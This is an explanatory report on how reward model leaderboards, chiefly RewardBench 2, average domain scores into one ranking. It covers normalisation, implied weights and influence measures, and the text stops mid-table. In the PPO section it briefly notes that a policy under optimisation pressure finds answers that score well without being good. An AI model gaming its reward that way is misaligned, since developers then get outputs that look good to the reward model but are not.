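# How reward model leaderboards combine many scores into one, and when the ranking misleads

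## What a reward model leaderboard measures and how it arrives at one score

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned from large amounts of text, when they try to make it more accurate, more helpful or less likely to assist with harm. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments. The language model they train or sample from using these scores is called the policy.

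Many reward models are free to download, and public leaderboards rank them. The most widely used is RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit, launched in March 2024. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues presented the current version in *RewardBench 2* (2025). It went online in June 2025, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark scores each reward model in six domains, which are groups of test items such as Math or Safety. The leaderboard then ranks the models by the average of their six scores, called the composite score.

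### How a reward model learns from preferred and rejected answers

The training data consist of prompts with two answers each. A person, an automatic check or another language model has marked one answer as the better ("chosen") and the other as the worse ("rejected"). In the usual design, developers take an existing language model and change its output so that, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it produces a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the comparisons. It sets the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ at

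$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters here. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the leader 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average of the following quantity, over all pairs in the data, as small as possible:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})\,-\,r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

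A pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. The pairs that the model still has in the wrong order therefore change it most during training.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes none of them. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and a 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another. When Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models treat the same answers, they first converted the scores into ranks because the score ranges vary widely from model to model. A leaderboard has to count how often a model scores the right answer highest, because averages of raw rewards wouldn't be comparable either.

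### Best-of-N, PPO and labelling pairs for DPO

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates $N$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the system returns the answer with the highest score, $\arg\max_j r_j$. The policy's weights do not change. Malik and colleagues used $N = 16$ in their best-of-N experiments.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, does change the weights. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes answers with better-than-expected scores more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises roughly

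$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the model it started from, KL a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty (0.05 in the main PPO runs for RewardBench 2). The penalty is there because a policy under enough pressure finds answers that score well without being good. PPO also confronts the reward model with answers that keep changing as the policy changes, which no fixed test set reproduces.

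Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no reward model while it runs. Developers can still use a reward model to choose the pairs. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. A DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model, because the amount by which DPO has raised an answer's probability works as an implicit reward. When the first leaderboard opened, Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement listed three DPO-trained chat models among the top five.

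### RewardBench 2 from item to rank

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased requests that real users typed to chatbots, and these were checked for overlap with twenty common language model tests. In five of the six domains, every prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four, and the item counts as a success if the correct answer scores highest. Random guessing yields 25%, compared with 50% on older benchmarks that pair one good answer with one bad one.

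| Domain | Items | What separates the right answer from the wrong ones | How the team established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, where the others contain subtle ones | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | Program code checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
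| Safety | 450 | Declines, wholly or in part, where the others comply | Rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the question, where the others drift off it | Built in: the wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Many right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow | Written and checked by hand |

The label "correct" is better verified in some rows than in others. Code can check, for example, that a text lacks the letter u. For Factuality, the team used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge correctness and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. For Focus, the team checked the method used to construct the items but did not filter individual items.

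Reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built from. To limit this advantage, the answers come from 20 different models. In Precise IF, however, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, a reward model would have to rank a poor answer that obeys the constraint against a good one that breaks it, and there is no agreed correct order.

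The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. A prompt like "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong one without strongly favoring any of the seven. The domain score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest right scores. If the right answers score between 5.5 and 6.0 and the highest-scoring wrong one gets 2.0, both checks succeed. If red scores 9.0, violet 3.0 and brown 2.0, the first check succeeds but the second fails, because the gap of 1 between violet and brown is far smaller than the gap of 6 between red and violet. A policy trained on such scores would learn to favor "red" more strongly than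 it learned to avoid "brown".

Some entries on the leaderboard are general-purpose language models prompted to judge answers, with no special training as reward models. The leaderboard tests them both by having them pick the best of the four answers and by having them rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, with partial credit if the right answer ties for the top rating. It reports the better of the two results, which gives these models a small edge because a conventional reward model gets only one attempt.

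The last step is the shortest. Each domain score is a percentage, and the composite score is their plain mean:

$$C = \frac{\text{Factuality} + \text{Precise IF} + \text{Math} + \text{Safety} + \text{Focus} + \text{Ties}}{6}.$$

The first-place model's average is (84.6 + 66.3 + 77.6 + 96.7 + 98.4 + 81.2) / 6 = 84.1. Each domain has equal weight regardless of how many items it contains, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

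These are the top ten rows of Malik and colleagues' published results, with the composite score in the last column. An asterisk marks a language model acting as a judge.

| Rank | Model | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| 2 | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b* | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
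| 3 | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b* | 84.6 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| 4 | Databricks PGRM | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| 7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| 8 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
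| 9 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4* | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The full table has 21 rows, the last with a score of 72.5, and the later calculations use all of them. The benchmark dates from June 2025, but the table is somewhat newer. PGRM, in fourth place here, was added around August 2025, according to the file history of Ai2's *reward-bench* leaderboard.

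Models with equal composite scores can have quite different strengths. INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 both score 76.5, but Opus scores almost nine points higher on Factuality and INF-ORM scores seven points higher on Safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks fifth, with the best Math score of the ten models and the worst Focus score.

The first-place model has kept its standing for a long time by this field's standards. A comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still has Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1, ahead of the other conventional reward models. The figure is underlined, which usually marks the second-best score and suggests that at least one other kind of method had overtaken it. *VERA* (October 2026), on a method for adapting language models that act as judges, reprinted the rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as its published reference points. Both are 2025 models, so those rows describe what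 general-purpose judges could do in 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, which has item-by-item results for 188 models, marks the benchmark as not saturated, so there is still room for higher scores.

RewardBench 2 averages from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in what they include. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, which does not fit its set-up, and sets aside 100 items from each of the other domains for development. Its average therefore covers five domains and 1,263 items, of which only 60 test precise instruction following. *VERA* keeps Ties but counts only whether the judge picks a right answer, ignoring the margins, and warns that its averages are not comparable with the published ones.

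### What other benchmarks count as a right answer

The first RewardBench counted an item as correct if the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. It had four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), plus a set of older tests with half weight. RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers to test whether a reward model favors polished answers over correct ones. It reports Easy, Normal and Hard scores. In the Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more impressive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 at 88.9 on Easy, 71.9 on Normal and 42.1 on Hard, for an average of 67.6. The average alone doesn't show that the Hard score is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

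RMB takes its prompts from real chats and uses a language model to judge which answer is better, so a high score means agreement with that judge. It contains both pairs and best-of-N items, and the format alone can change a score substantially. On the safety and code portions, *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.7 on pairs and 59.7 on best-of-N items. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. One uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from anonymous models. The other uses five existing tests with known solutions, such as MATH and MMLU, to check whether the reward model favours correct answers.

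Reward model benchmarks agree on which models are broken but much less on the order of the working ones, which is what people consult a leaderboard for. Malik and colleagues scored 17 reward models of their own on each benchmark and found that RewardBench 2 correlates at 0.97 with the first RewardBench, 0.96 with RM-Bench, 0.95 with the correctness part of PPE and 0.89 with its human preferences part. But three of the 17 were very weak models included as a contrast, with RewardBench 2 scores of about 41, 22 and 6, and every benchmark separates them from the rest. For the remaining 14, the published scores give a correlation of 0.78 with RM-Bench and only 0.46 with PPE's human preferences part.

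The benchmarks all compute their final score as a plain mean. *RM-OPD* does the same across several benchmarks, averaging the scores on 16 of their subsets with equal weight.

### The leaderboard score as a composite indicator

Statisticians call such a number a composite indicator, an index that combines several measures, based on an underlying model, to capture something no single measure can. Governments and international bodies publish well over a hundred of them, on subjects like competitiveness and sustainable development, mostly to rank countries. The usual guide to building them is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook describes ten steps. Some, such as filling in missing data, have little bearing on RewardBench 2. The relevant steps correspond to the leaderboard as follows.

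| Step | What the builder has to settle | What RewardBench 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | What the index is supposed to measure, and its parts | Aims at several skills useful in post-training; leaves "overall quality" undefined |
| Choice of measures | Which measures represent those parts | Reworks three domains from older benchmarks and adds three |
| Normalisation | How to put the measures on a common scale | Uses the percentages as they are |
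| Weighting | How much each measure counts | One sixth each |
| Aggregation | How far a high score may make up for a low one | Arithmetic mean, so a point is a point wherever it comes from |
| Robustness testing | Whether the ranks survive other reasonable choices | Prints one score per model, without bounds |

None of these entries is a mistake. Most composite indicators use equal weights. The OECD handbook acknowledges that there is no objective way to set weights, and accepts this as long as the builder is open about the choice. It also notes that some statisticians object to combining separate measures at all because the weighting is arbitrary. Defenders reply that a single figure summarises something real and that people pay attention to it. Both points hold for reward models, and few people would study six columns for 188 models.

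The handbook puts the framework first because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." Its model case is gross domestic product, where economic theory supplies the definition and market prices supply the weights. Reward models have no equivalent of prices to set the weights, which raises the question of what "overall reward model quality" could mean.

Quality might mean usefulness. Malik and colleagues come close to this definition when they write that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model performs in its applications, so that developers don't have to try it out. RewardBench 2 does this much better for best-of-N than for PPO. But usefulness in this sense does not explain the choice of domains. Focus and Ties had a weaker connection to the applications the team tested, and the team kept both, arguing that they capture valuable abilities those applications did not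 exercise. That argument is sensible, but it treats quality as breadth of competence.

Quality could also mean the share of everyday requests on which the reward model picks the best answer. The domains would then need weights in proportion to traffic, and it seems unlikely that one request in six has a long list of equally good answers. Nathan Lambert, last author on the RewardBench 2 paper, seems to favour leaving the definition to the user. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert recommends choosing by the dimensions that matter for one's own purpose over "a narrow one-size-fits-all score". Users can do that with the domain columns, but the ranking gives every domain a fixed weight of one sixth.

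The *VERA* experiments, which trained judges on general preference data with no safety objective, show how much the definition of the score matters. At the 14-billion-parameter size, Safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%, but the other five domains improved by about five points on average, so the mean of all six rose from 67.1% to 67.4%. The judge's overall score improved slightly even though it had become far less useful to a developer who needed it to recognise harmful answers.

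## Putting scores from different domains on one scale

A plain mean counts a percentage point the same in every domain, so a judge in the *VERA* experiments could become much worse at Safety and still raise its average slightly. Normalisation rescales the domain scores to a different unit before averaging. The OECD handbook lists nine ways to do this. Three of them matter for a reward model leaderboard (min-max scaling, z-scores and ranks), as does a correction for guessing that comes from language model testing.

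### Five ways to express the same score

A model's score in a domain is $s$, a fraction between 0 and 1, and the score expected from random guessing is $c$. The minimum, maximum, mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (how widely scores spread around their mean) are calculated across the models on the list. The last column shows the result of applying each method to Gemini 2.5 Pro's Safety score in RewardBench 2.

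| Method | Formula | Two gaps count as equal if they cover the same | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage | $s$ | number of percentage points | 88.1% |
| Chance correction | $(s-c)/(1-c)$ | share of the way from guessing to a perfect score | 0.84 |
| Min-max | $(s-\min)/(\max-\min)$ | share of the gap between the worst and best listed model | 0 |
| Z-score | $(s-\bar{s})/\sigma$ | number of standard deviations | −1.7 |
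| Rank | place in the domain | number of places | 21st of 21 |

Min-max scaling gives a zero to a judge that finds the right answer on 88% of the Safety items, because the other 20 models in the published table did slightly better. That may be reasonable if the composite score is used only to compare these 21 models, but the scaled scores no longer show whether any of them is good enough at Safety.

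Ranks discard the most information. In the Focus domain, the models in 2nd and 7th place are 1.4 points apart, and the two at the bottom are 3.6 points apart. Ranking turns the first gap into five places and the second into one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, and calls a method ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task, and cardinal otherwise. Ordinal methods can combine measures that have no common unit. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight of them for this reason, arguing that a mean of raw scores assumes all the task metrics are of the same kind. Five of the six RewardBench 2 domains meet that condition, but Ties does not, because it has its own scoring rule.

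### Why rescaling a domain changes its weight

Suppose a leaderboard applies min-max scaling to its six domains and then takes the plain mean. Let $m_k$ be the lowest score in domain $k$ and $r_k$ its range, the highest score minus the lowest. The composite score is then

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{s_k-m_k}{r_k} \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{1}{6\,r_k}\,s_k \;-\; \text{a constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of the raw scores, with each domain's weight proportional to $1/r_k$. Z-scores work the same way, with weights proportional to $1/\sigma_k$. So although the formula still gives each normalized score a weight of one sixth, the models on the list determine how much a raw point in one domain counts relative to a raw point in another.

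Linearly rescaling the domain scores can change the ranking by mean score only if the rescaling differs between domains. Replacing every $s_k$ with $a + b\,s_k$, where $b$ is positive, changes the mean $C$ to $a + bC$, which leaves the models in the same order. This does not hold for geometric means, which are discussed later.

Those differences are large in Malik and colleagues' table of 21 models. The weights below are this report's own calculations from the published scores, rescaled to add up to 100%.

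| Domain | Lowest | Highest | Range | Standard deviation | Weight, raw | Weight, min-max | Weight, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 67.4 | 87.2 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 16.7% | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| Precise IF | 35.0 | 66.3 | 31.3 | 8.0 | 16.7% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| Math | 61.7 | 89.8 | 28.1 | 6.8 | 16.7% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Safety | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 16.7% | 34.4% | 32.7% |
| Focus | 80.5 | 98.4 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 16.7% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
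| Ties | 67.2 | 90.6 | 23.4 | 7.0 | 16.7% | 12.9% | 11.8% |

Under min-max scaling, Safety makes up a third of the composite score. One point in Safety is worth about 3.6 points in Precise IF (31.3/8.8), up from one before scaling. The handbook warns that min-max scaling widens the range of a measure whose values lie close together, which increases its effect on the composite.

The first four models keep the same ranks under all four methods in the next table, but the order below them changes a good deal. These ranks are also this report's own calculations, and an equals sign marks a tie.

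| Model | Raw mean | Min-max | Z-scores | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8= |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 9 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 11= |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 8= |

Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 5th to 9th under min-max scaling, nearly tied with the model in 10th. It has the best Math score and the second-best Precise IF score, but these two domains have the widest ranges, so min-max scaling reduces their influence most. It is also last in Safety and Focus, so its scaled score in both is zero. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 climbs seven places because it has the highest Safety score and its very low Precise IF score of 37.5 lowers its combined score much less after scaling.

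I doubt that anyone who set out to weight the six domains would arrive at 34% for Safety and 10% for following precise instructions.

 The weights follow from nothing more than how far apart the scores of these particular models lie.

### When the list of models changes

Because the implied weights depend on which models are listed, adding one weak model can change the order of the others. Suppose a 22nd model joins with 50% on Safety and scores equal to the lowest existing ones in the other five domains. It comes last, but the Safety range grows from 8.8 to 46.9 points, and the implied weight of Safety falls from 34% to 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rises from 9th to 6th, although neither its answers nor those of its rivals have changed. Reward models this weak exist, including the three that Malik and colleagues trained as a contrast. The factor of 3.6 therefore applies to this table of strong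 models and would change if weaker ones were added.

Z-scores are less sensitive to a single extreme entry, because the standard deviation depends on all the models, but they still change when models are added or removed. Ranks resist outliers but also depend on which models are listed. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 share 8th place by mean rank. The model at the bottom of the published table, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1, beats Gemini in three domains and the Skywork model in none. Removing it would move Gemini up one place in each of those three domains and put Gemini ahead of the Skywork model.

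Builders of composite indicators can reduce these problems by limiting extreme values before rescaling. According to the OECD handbook, the Environmental Sustainability Index sets any value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile to that percentile. Builders can also keep using the minimum and maximum from a fixed starting year, though later scores may then exceed 1.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, fix the scale to reference methods instead. Their benchmark has 140 machine learning research tasks, with metrics in many different units. For each metric, the worst of the human-designed baselines gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. If the metric has a known limit $b$, a result $x$ gets

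$$\left(\frac{x-f}{b-f}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $f$ is the worst baseline and the exponent $\gamma$ puts the best baseline at exactly 0.5. With baselines at 60 and 90 and a limit of 100, a result of 95 gets about 0.72. New submissions leave the scale alone. A reward model leaderboard could do the same with a few reference models from its launch date, but the choice of those models would still set the weights, once and for all.

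### Correcting for guessing

Chance correction uses only the format of the test, so it doesn't require a list of models. It maps the expected score from guessing, $c$, to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. A score of 60% becomes 0.20 on pairs ($c = 0.5$) and 0.47 on items with four options ($c = 0.25$).

The best-known use of this rescaling is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked general language models, not reward models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained the change in 2024 and acknowledged that it amounts to changing each benchmark's weight. Rescaling multiplies the weight by $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the score expected from random guessing. The multiplier is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for items with one correct answer in four, and 1 for questions that nobody can answer by guessing.

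The announcement gives an example with two hard tests, one with free answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25, but after the correction B leads, 5 to 2 by the formula. This reversal depends on an extra rule, set out in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, that replaces any score below chance with zero. Without that rule, B's 40, which is below chance, would become −20, giving B an average of −5 and leaving A in front.

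Setting negative corrected scores to zero makes sense if a score below chance is bad luck, but for reward models it often isn't. For example, the Skywork model that scored 42.1 on the Hard part of RM-Bench has a corrected score of −0.16. Setting this to zero would equate a model that tends to prefer the wrong answer with one that guesses, even though training a policy on the first would push it toward wrong answers.

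The chance level can be hard to determine. Hugging Face corrects for chance separately in each part of a mixed benchmark. MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, has parts with two, five and three options, so raw scores of 70%, 40% and 60% become 40, 25 and 40. For MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, the leaderboard assumed ten options throughout, but the forum user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that 17% of the questions have between three and nine. The true chance level must therefore lie between 10.2% and 14.0%, so the assumption introduced a small error into every model's score.

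Chance correction changes little within RewardBench 2. Five domains have the same 25% chance level, so they all get the same rescaling. In the sixth, Ties, a random scorer would almost never put every right answer above every wrong one. For the rainbow question, which has seven right answers, it would rank a single wrong answer last only one time in eight. If the chance level for Ties is zero, correcting the other five domains lowers the weight of Ties from 16.7% to 13.0%, and the top eight models keep their ranks (own calculation).

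### Averages over several benchmarks

Chance levels matter more when a paper averages whole benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 judges and reward models on seven benchmarks and reports an "Overall" score, the plain mean of the seven accuracies. One of the benchmarks, RewardBench 2, has four answers per item. The paper defines its judges' task as choosing between two answers. If the other six benchmarks all have that format, a model that guessed throughout would get an Overall score of about 0.46.

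Raw averages in such a table make weak models look better than they are. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has an Overall score of 0.52, but only 0.11 after correction for chance. GPT-5, in first place, drops from 0.75 to 0.51. The correction also cuts the weight of RewardBench 2 by a third relative to the other benchmarks, but only two pairs of neighbours among the 22 models swap places (own calculation).

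The spread of the scores matters more here than the chance level. RewardBench 2 results run from 0.31 to 0.83, a range of 0.53, while no other benchmark in the table has a range above 0.24. RewardBench 2 therefore does much more to separate the models than any other test. Min-max scaling would remove this extra influence and lift Gemini 2.5 Pro from fourth to third, past RM-NLHF-Qwen-32B, the larger of the two models the paper introduces.

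Benchmarks also differ in their ceilings. On two of the seven, WQ_Arena and WPB, no model scores above 0.66. This may mean that the models are poor at the task, or that the labels record preferences on which people disagree, in which case even an ideal judge would score well below 100%. If the ceiling $u$ were known, the natural correction would be $(s-c)/(u-c)$. On pairs, where chance $c$ is 0.5, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.30 if the ceiling is 1, and 0.50 if it is 0.8. Lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.75 doubles the benchmark's weight. Estimating $u$ would take repeated judgments of the same items by different people, and guessing it would make the benchmark's weight a guess too.

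*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 benchmarks, some of which use metrics with no theoretical maximum. For those metrics, it sets the top of the scale at 1.25 times the best observed result, so the current leader always gets 80. A model's score therefore depends again on the other models in the list. If the best result rises from 200 to 250, a model that stays at 200 falls from 80 to 64.

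On tests near their ceiling, small gaps between top models are often noise, which is a good reason to be careful about stretching their scores. The Safety test in RewardBench 2 has 450 items, so a score around 92% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Min-max scaling turns that error into 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even raw scores need checking before anyone compares them across papers. Wang and colleagues list INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 80.7 on RewardBench 2, against 76.5 in the published table, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 71.2, against 79.5. For the conventional reward models, they probably pooled the items instead of averaging the domain scores. Pooling the five domains other than Ties gives 81.0 for INF-ORM and 80.1 for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, close to the 80.7 and 80.0 in their table. Their Overall score for RM-NLHF-Qwen-7B also looks like a mistake. It is printed as 0.6481, but the seven scores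 beside it average 0.6344, which would put the model behind DeepSeek-V3 instead of ahead of it. Readers can catch these discrepancies only because the table shows plain accuracies.

### The case for raw percentages

The OECD handbook allows normalisation to be skipped in some cases. Its example is an index of how ready businesses are for electronic commerce, in which every measure is already a percentage of enterprises. It argues that normalising these measures would obscure the issue and lose the information in the percentages. Most of the scores in RewardBench 2 are also percentages. A Safety score of 88.1 means that the model picked the right answer on about 88 of every 100 items, which a reader can understand without seeing any other model's score.

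Raw percentages also don't change when other models join the leaderboard. The composite score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B meant the same in June 2026 as when it was first published. On a min-max scale, its score would be 0.835 among these 21 models and would change if a new model set a new high or low. Relative scales also can't show overall progress. If every reward model improved by five points in every domain, all the z-scores, ranks and min-max scores would stay the same.

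When a leaderboard averages raw percentages, a point counts the same whether it comes from a domain where models differ by 9 points or by 31, so the widely spread domains affect the ranking more than their equal weights suggest. A builder who wants Safety to count for more can keep the raw percentages and give Safety a larger weight in the formula, where users can see the weight and disagree with it.

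## Nominal weights and actual influence

Giving Safety a larger nominal weight, the weight used in the formula, does not guarantee that it will affect the ranking more. Nominal weights set how many points in one domain make up for a point in another. A domain's effective influence is its share of the variation in the composite score. It depends on the domain's nominal weight, how widely the models' scores in that domain vary, and whether those scores rise and fall with scores in the other domains. All six domains of RewardBench 2 have the same nominal weight, but among the 21 models in the published table, Precise IF has about forty times the influence of Safety.

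### What a weight fixes

With weights $w_k$, the composite score is $C=\sum_k w_k s_k$. A gain of $w_i/w_j$ points in domain $j$ offsets a one-point loss in domain $i$. On RewardBench 2 this ratio is always 1. If Safety had a weight of one third and the other five domains shared the rest equally, offsetting a one-point loss in Safety would take a 2.5-point gain in Math.

The weights in a combined score set how large a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. But if every model gets the same score on a component, that component explains none of the difference between their combined scores, whatever its weight.

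Most people read weights as statements of importance, and index builders often collect them that way. In the budget allocation method, for example, experts divide 100 points among the measures according to how important they consider each one. The formula then uses those points as exchange rates, which determine how much gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another, although the experts were not asked to judge this.

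### Measuring influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates the problem with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. Suppose the three measures are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the final rating is then 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others, so publications account for most of the variation in the ratings despite the equal weights. (The paper prints 1/63 instead of 1/9, apparently a slip, since the three values should add up to 1.)

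Even if the dean rescaled all three measures to the same variance, they might not influence the rating equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their squared correlations with the rating are 0.66 each, against 0.23 for publications. Staff who do well at teaching tend to do well at administration too, so the two measures push the rating in the same direction.

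To measure influence in general, Paruolo and colleagues use a quantity they call the main effect:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}.$$

Here $y$ is the index, $x_i$ is one of its measures, and $E[y\mid x_i]$ is the average index value among units with a given value of $x_i$. If this average changes a lot as $x_i$ changes, the measure has a large main effect. $S_i$ is also the fraction by which the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if $x_i$ were held fixed. When the relation between $x_i$ and $y$ is linear, $S_i$ equals their squared correlation. For curved relations, Paruolo and colleagues estimate the average with a smoothing method. Main effects can add up to more than 1 because correlated measures account for some of the same variation.

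They applied this to two university league tables, the Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU) and the Times Higher Education Supplement ranking (THES), and to the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), among others. Some of the results follow.

| Index | Measure | Nominal weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| THES 2008 | Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| THES 2008 | Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 |
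| THES 2008 | Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 |
| ARWU 2008 | Alumni with a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal | 10% | 0.65 |
| ARWU 2008 | Highly cited researchers | 20% | 0.85 |
| HDI 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| HDI 2009 | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| HDI 2009 | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| HDI 2009 | GDP per capita | 33% | 0.84 |

In the THES ranking, the number of teachers per student, which was meant to represent teaching quality, had twice the weight of recruiters' opinions but well under half their influence. In the HDI, enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy and about the same influence. The four HDI measures are so strongly correlated, at 0.74 on average, that each puts the countries in roughly the same order, and the weights in such an index are "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 version of the HDI gave its three parts equal weights, and their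 influence was nearly equal, with main effects of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90.

Negative correlations caused the largest mismatch between weight and influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, two sevenths each. Holding "sustainable use of resources" fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variance of the index, while holding "sustainable world" fixed would have removed less than a tenth. Countries that did well on some parts of the index tended to do badly on others, so their scores partly cancelled out.

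### Which domains decide the RewardBench 2 ranking

The table below applies the same idea to the published scores. The main effects are squared correlations, because fitting curves to only 21 models would add little. The covariance share, $w_i\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,y)/\operatorname{Var}(y)$, is an older measure of influence from educational testing. Its values always add up to 100%, so they are easy to compare with the nominal weights, but Paruolo and colleagues prefer the main effect because covariance shares can be negative. The last column covers 18 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. All figures are this report's own calculations.

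| Domain | Nominal weight | Covariance share, 21 top models | Main effect, 21 top models | Main effect, 18 trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 16.7% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Precise IF | 16.7% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Math | 16.7% | 24% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
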